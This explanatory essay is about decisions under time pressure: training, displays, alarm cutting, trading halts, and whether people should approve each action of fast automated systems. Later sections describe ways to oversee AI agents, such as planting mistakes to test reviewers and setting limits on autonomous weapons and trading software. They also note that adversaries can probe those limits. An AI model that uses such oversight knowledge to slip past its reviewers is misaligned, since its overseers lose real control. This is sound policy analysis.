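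Stress inoculation training is an older method that began as a treatment for phobias. It first explains stress, then teaches ways of coping such as relaxation, and finally has people use them in increasingly realistic conditions. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The training had a correlation of 0.51 with lower anxiety about the task but only 0.30, or about 0.6 standard deviations, with better performance. The correlation with performance was 0.48 when people rehearsed by acting out the situation and 0.16 when they only imagined it. Imagining worked better for reducing anxiety about the task, so a trainer who relies on how confident people feel afterwards could choose the method that helps performance less. Only one of the performance tests took place outside a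 laboratory.

The evidence for mental techniques is weaker when people learn them without practising the task under pressure. *Effectiveness of Finnish SISU training in enhancing prehospital personnels' work performance* describes a trial in which 61 emergency medicine residents learned breathing exercises, positive self-talk and similar skills, but the training had no significant benefit. In *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance*, Bosshard and Gomez (2024) found that teaching people to see stress as useful improved performance by 0.23 standard deviations.

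Training can also make people faster. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, randomly assigned 52 police cadets to one of two training sessions lasting 35 to 40 minutes. One session taught them where to look and how to tell a weapon from a harmless object, and the other taught conventional marksmanship. When cadets faced filmed suspects who drew either a gun or something like a phone, average response time fell from 1.12 to 0.82 seconds in the first group and rose from 1.01 to 1.16 seconds in the second.

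Nobody in either group shot an unarmed suspect, before or after training. But each cadet faced only one scored scenario with an unarmed suspect in each test, so the tests could have missed an increase in these shootings. Even if training had raised the chance of shooting an unarmed suspect to 10%, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the group's 27 cadets would do so.

Faster recognition helps only if people recognise the right thing, and work often gives them little feedback. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) evaluates the ShadowBox method, in which trainees rank the options in a written scenario and then compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts. Trainees can work through years' worth of rare events this way without an expert in the room, but they also learn the panel's mistakes.

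### Three questions before acting

UK fire commanders usually go straight from assessing a situation to acting on it. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested whether a short check could change this without slowing commanders down. One group watched film of a flood rescue involving a trapped car and practised asking themselves three questions before each action: what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefit justified the risk. A control group watched the same film and explained their decisions in the usual way. Both sessions took about an hour, and both groups then ran simulated incidents.

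In all three experiments, commanders who had learned the questions were more likely to state a plan before acting. The table shows how often commanders in each group said what they expected to happen next and how quickly they responded to unexpected events.

| Setting | Commanders | Predictions, usual training | Predictions, three questions | Response time, usual training | Response time, three questions |
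|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 5.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Training ground, no fire | 10 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Real fire in an empty building | 24 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |

In the most realistic test, the commanders who used the questions took 1.2 seconds longer to respond. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, and *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* cites the study as evidence that the questions do not slow people down. But with only 12 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from slightly faster responses to a delay of about 2.6 seconds. A delay that long could matter if a floor is about to collapse, though it hardly matters if the commander has two minutes.

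The training also encouraged commanders to put their reasons into words, so they may have talked more about their plans without planning more. Talking more could still help, because a crew can't follow a plan it hasn't heard. However, Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not measure whether crews understood more or decisions improved. Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* reports that the wider research programme led to changes in national guidance and training, so many commanders may now use a method whose effect on decisions nobody has established.

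### Displays that do some of the work

In 1990 the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress in response to the Vincennes disaster. The ship's displays had shown an aircraft's altitude as a number, so crew members had to remember earlier readings to tell whether it was climbing. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues built a display that plotted altitude and distance over time and listed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat. They tested it with eight pairs of experienced officers in simulated encounters. With the new display, the officers picked out more of the important aircraft early, asked fewer clarifying questions, and took more of the defensive steps that the situation called for.

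The display saves time on detecting and understanding, while the officer still makes the choice. However, the test was small, and a clear display can make wrong data more convincing. For example, if the system has attached another plane's military code to an airliner, the code will appear in the list as evidence of a threat.

The Navy programme also trained teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that teams performed better after learning to recognise signs of stress and to pass on information before being asked. Fewer requests leave the commander more time to think. But mistaken reports can also spread quickly this way unless somebody checks where they came from.

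Designers of industrial control rooms have made similar changes. At NOVA Chemicals in Canada, Jamie Errington and colleagues compared how two groups of operators dealt with simulated faults. One group used conventional screens, and the other used redesigned screens that gave a better overview of the plant and reserved bright colours for problems.

| | Conventional screens | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|
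| Faults noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Faults dealt with successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to deal with a fault | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The researchers changed many things at once, so it is unclear which changes helped, and differences between the two groups of operators may also have contributed. Still, noticing a fault before the alarm gives operators more time to act and shortens their response.

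Hospitals provide good before-and-after figures for cutting alarms. In 2014 Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center, where staff changed the limits that set off alarms and silenced a class of minor warnings. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, or from about one every seven seconds to one a minute. The hospital reported no resulting harm to patients, but the six-week trial might have been too short for a rare missed emergency to occur.

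Wider limits also delay some alarms. If a patient's heart rate is rising by two beats a minute every minute, raising the limit from 120 to 130 delays the alarm by five minutes. The nurse is interrupted less often but has less time to respond when the alarm is real. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much faster nurses respond when alarms are rare. Operators in the 1989 plant study did worse with a display that had 80% fewer alarms, so managers need to measure responses as well as count alarms.

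### Deciding in advance

Before every take-off, airline pilots calculate a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they stop, and if it fails above V1, they continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. Engineers and pilots have already accounted for runway length, aircraft weight and braking strength, so the crew only has to compare two numbers, which takes almost none of the time available.

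Following a fixed rule leaves no room to respond to an unforeseen case. In March 2017, a charter flight was taking off from Willow Run airport in Michigan when the captain found that the nose would not lift. The aircraft was already above V1, the speed beyond which pilots are trained to continue a takeoff, but the captain stopped anyway. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and all 116 people on board survived. A jammed control surface had made it impossible to fly, and investigators agreed with the captain's decision.

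An organisation can state when people may depart from its rules. UK fire services do this and call it operational discretion. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* found that firefighters used discretion more in a scenario that did not justify it than in one that did, perhaps partly because the two scenarios caused different amounts of stress. Allowing exceptions therefore does not guarantee that people will make them in the right cases, and the cases that need them are likely to be stressful.

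### Buying time

Slowing a system down can increase the time budget by more than one might expect. At 30 miles per hour, the driver in the earlier example had 1.28 seconds before the brakes had to come on. At 20 miles per hour, the stopping distance falls from 12.8 to 5.7 metres and the car takes longer to reach the point where braking must begin, so the driver has 2.7 seconds, more than twice as long. The drawback is that each mile takes 50% longer to drive.

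A safe default state gives operators much more time. Germany's nuclear safety rules require that automatic systems be able to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action. Designers accept that people can't reliably diagnose a reactor fault in two minutes, so they design the plant so that operators don't have to. This requires more equipment, and the plant will sometimes shut down unnecessarily.

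Some systems have no safe default. An aeroplane can't stop in the air the way a train can stop on the track, and switching off a ventilator may kill the patient. Even where stopping is possible, it can replace one danger with another, as when a car halts in the middle lane of a motorway.

An enforced delay helps if waiting does little harm. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they look into possible fraud. The delay removes the time pressure on a customer whom a criminal has told to act immediately, but it may also make a customer with a legitimate payment miss the deadline for buying a house.

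### When a market stops

Trading halts, or circuit breakers, pause trading across a whole market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The price of a widely traded futures contract fell by 1.7% in 15 seconds before an automatic safeguard paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to rise. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but it gave traders and their programs time to place new buy orders. The pause covered only the futures, and the prices of many individual shares kept falling.

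US exchanges also have a longer halt meant to give people time to think. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. During a halt, investors can check the news and find the money to buy, but anyone who urgently needs to sell has to wait.

Critics of trading halts argue that an approaching halt makes people sell sooner, which they call the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash by the end of the day might prefer to sell gradually, but will sell everything now if the market looks likely to close. If many investors do this, their selling triggers the halt they wanted to avoid. In a mathematical model of this effect by Hui Chen and colleagues, investors who had borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as a halt came closer, and prices became more volatile.

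China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell by 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market reached the first limit 13 minutes after opening and the second within about two minutes of restarting. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days. But investors were already worried about the currency and a wave of sales by large shareholders, so the market might have fallen by 7% anyway. The limits were also so close together that a further fall of about 2% was enough to end the day's trading.

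Better evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. In a 2003 study of daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, David Cho and colleagues found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weakly towards the lower one, the one that matters for panic selling. In March 2020, US share trading halted on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, and found no significant magnet effect. However, its members had helped to design the system, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, so there was little trading before them to study. The magnet effect is plausible, especially when a second limit lies just beyond the first, but nobody has shown that it usually outweighs the benefit of a pause.

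### Sending fewer decisions to people

In the earlier queue example, if software handles 12 of the 54 items that arrive each hour, the average time to finish one falls from ten minutes to 3.3, but nobody sees those 12. If one in 1,000 of them is dangerous, the reviewer will miss about one dangerous item every two weeks of full-time work.

Conklin and colleagues propose varying the number of cyber alerts on submarines with how busy the operator is. Their system would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, rather than measuring the operator directly with devices such as heart monitors. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 vessels nearby, or three changes of course or speed within an hour would each count as high workload. The system would separately estimate exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside.

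Software would then choose whether to handle an alert itself, show the operator its riskiest step, ask the operator for a full review, or send the alert to specialists on shore. If the crew were evading a torpedo with no outside connection, minor alerts would wait. During a routine communications session, when the crew has time and the network is exposed, more alerts would reach the operator. When workload and exposure are both high, the choice would depend on the alert's importance and whether the submarine can contact the shore.

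Conklin and colleagues have only proposed this design. They have not calibrated the thresholds or tested whether the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts. They recognise that operators may come to trust the software too much, so they would record every hidden alert and sometimes make the operator review one. An attacker might also exploit the design by making the crew look busy. They warn that attackers could influence some signals, including the number of alerts, but they still include alert volume in the workload estimate.

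Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting out in advance what an AI agent may do without asking, and grouping related actions for people to review. They also suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular work without AI to maintain skills. They draw on earlier research but do not test these ideas in the paper.

They also suggest that an employer plant known mistakes among the agent's actions and count how many the reviewer catches, which would show whether their other suggestions work. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. At 33 seconds each, those 50 checks take about 27 minutes. Planting mistakes also makes them less rare, which should help the reviewer keep looking for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring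 is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff rather than support them.

### Should a person approve every action?

Some systems act so fast that no training or display will let a person keep up. Whether to make them wait for approval depends on the cost of mistakes and the cost of delay. Suppose a share p of the system's actions are wrong, the reviewer catches a share q of those, each wrong action does harm H, and each review costs D through delay. If the reviewer blocks no correct actions, review is worthwhile when

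p × q × H > D.

If 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, reviewing every action is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 200 times as much harm as a delay. Wrongly disconnecting an office laptop from a network wastes an hour's work, while waiting may let an intruder spread, so automatic disconnection makes sense. Wrongly bombing a house is irreversible, and if the target is not about to attack anyone, waiting may do little harm.

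Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that requiring humans to approve a system's recommendations will be a serious disadvantage in high-intensity war. Commanders will face more decisions than they can handle, and each delay will make later decisions more outdated. They will respond by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without checking, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Human control will still cause delays but provide much less benefit, and the improvised changes may cause new failures.

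They assume that the enemy will not wait, which makes D large, and that hurried reviewers catch little, which makes q small. The second assumption has good support, but it shows only that hurried review does little good. Removing the reviewer saves time but leaves all the machine's mistakes in place, so the argument holds only if those mistakes are also rare or do little harm compared with delay. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to limit risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using a machine for advice, but they offer little evidence for this.

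Speed is easier to justify when defending computer networks. According to an industry tracker cited in a Cipher Brief opinion piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. This average covers only flaws that someone attacked, so it does not mean that every flaw is urgent. But a repair that waits two days for approval may come too late, and engineers can usually undo a bad repair on an isolated machine.

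Others would slow or restrict systems that people can't supervise. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to limit the targets, location and duration of use for the rest. A weapon that fires only at incoming missiles, for ten minutes, over open sea, is unlikely to kill a civilian even if nobody approves each shot. People who favor such limits give great weight to avoiding irreversible mistakes. They also assume that slower action won't lose the war, either because the other side accepts the same limits or because speed matters less than advocates of faster systems think.

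Shared limits on speed are easier to impose in a market than between enemies, because an exchange can make every trader follow its rules, while no equivalent authority can make an enemy wait. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second, so that traders would gain almost nothing by being a few millionths of a second faster.

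A third possibility is for people to set the limits and judge the results while the system handles individual actions by itself. US stockbrokers already have to work partly this way. Under a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, they must have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, so no person has to read thousands of orders a second. Their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

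This approach assumes that people can foresee which kinds of mistake matter and set limits to catch them, and that any damage within those limits is small enough to fix later. Knight Capital was subject to the rule when its trading software malfunctioned in 2012. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

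The approach is harder to use against an adversary, who can learn the limits and try to do damage just below them. It also shifts responsibility. The Cipher Brief piece argues that if operators can't judge a decision, more of the responsibility for it belongs to the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do. It recommends that organisations either slow or narrow a system until people can properly review its decisions, or admit that the system decides by itself and design its controls accordingly. Having a person only sign off adds delay and leaves them to take the blame for decisions they had no time to judge.
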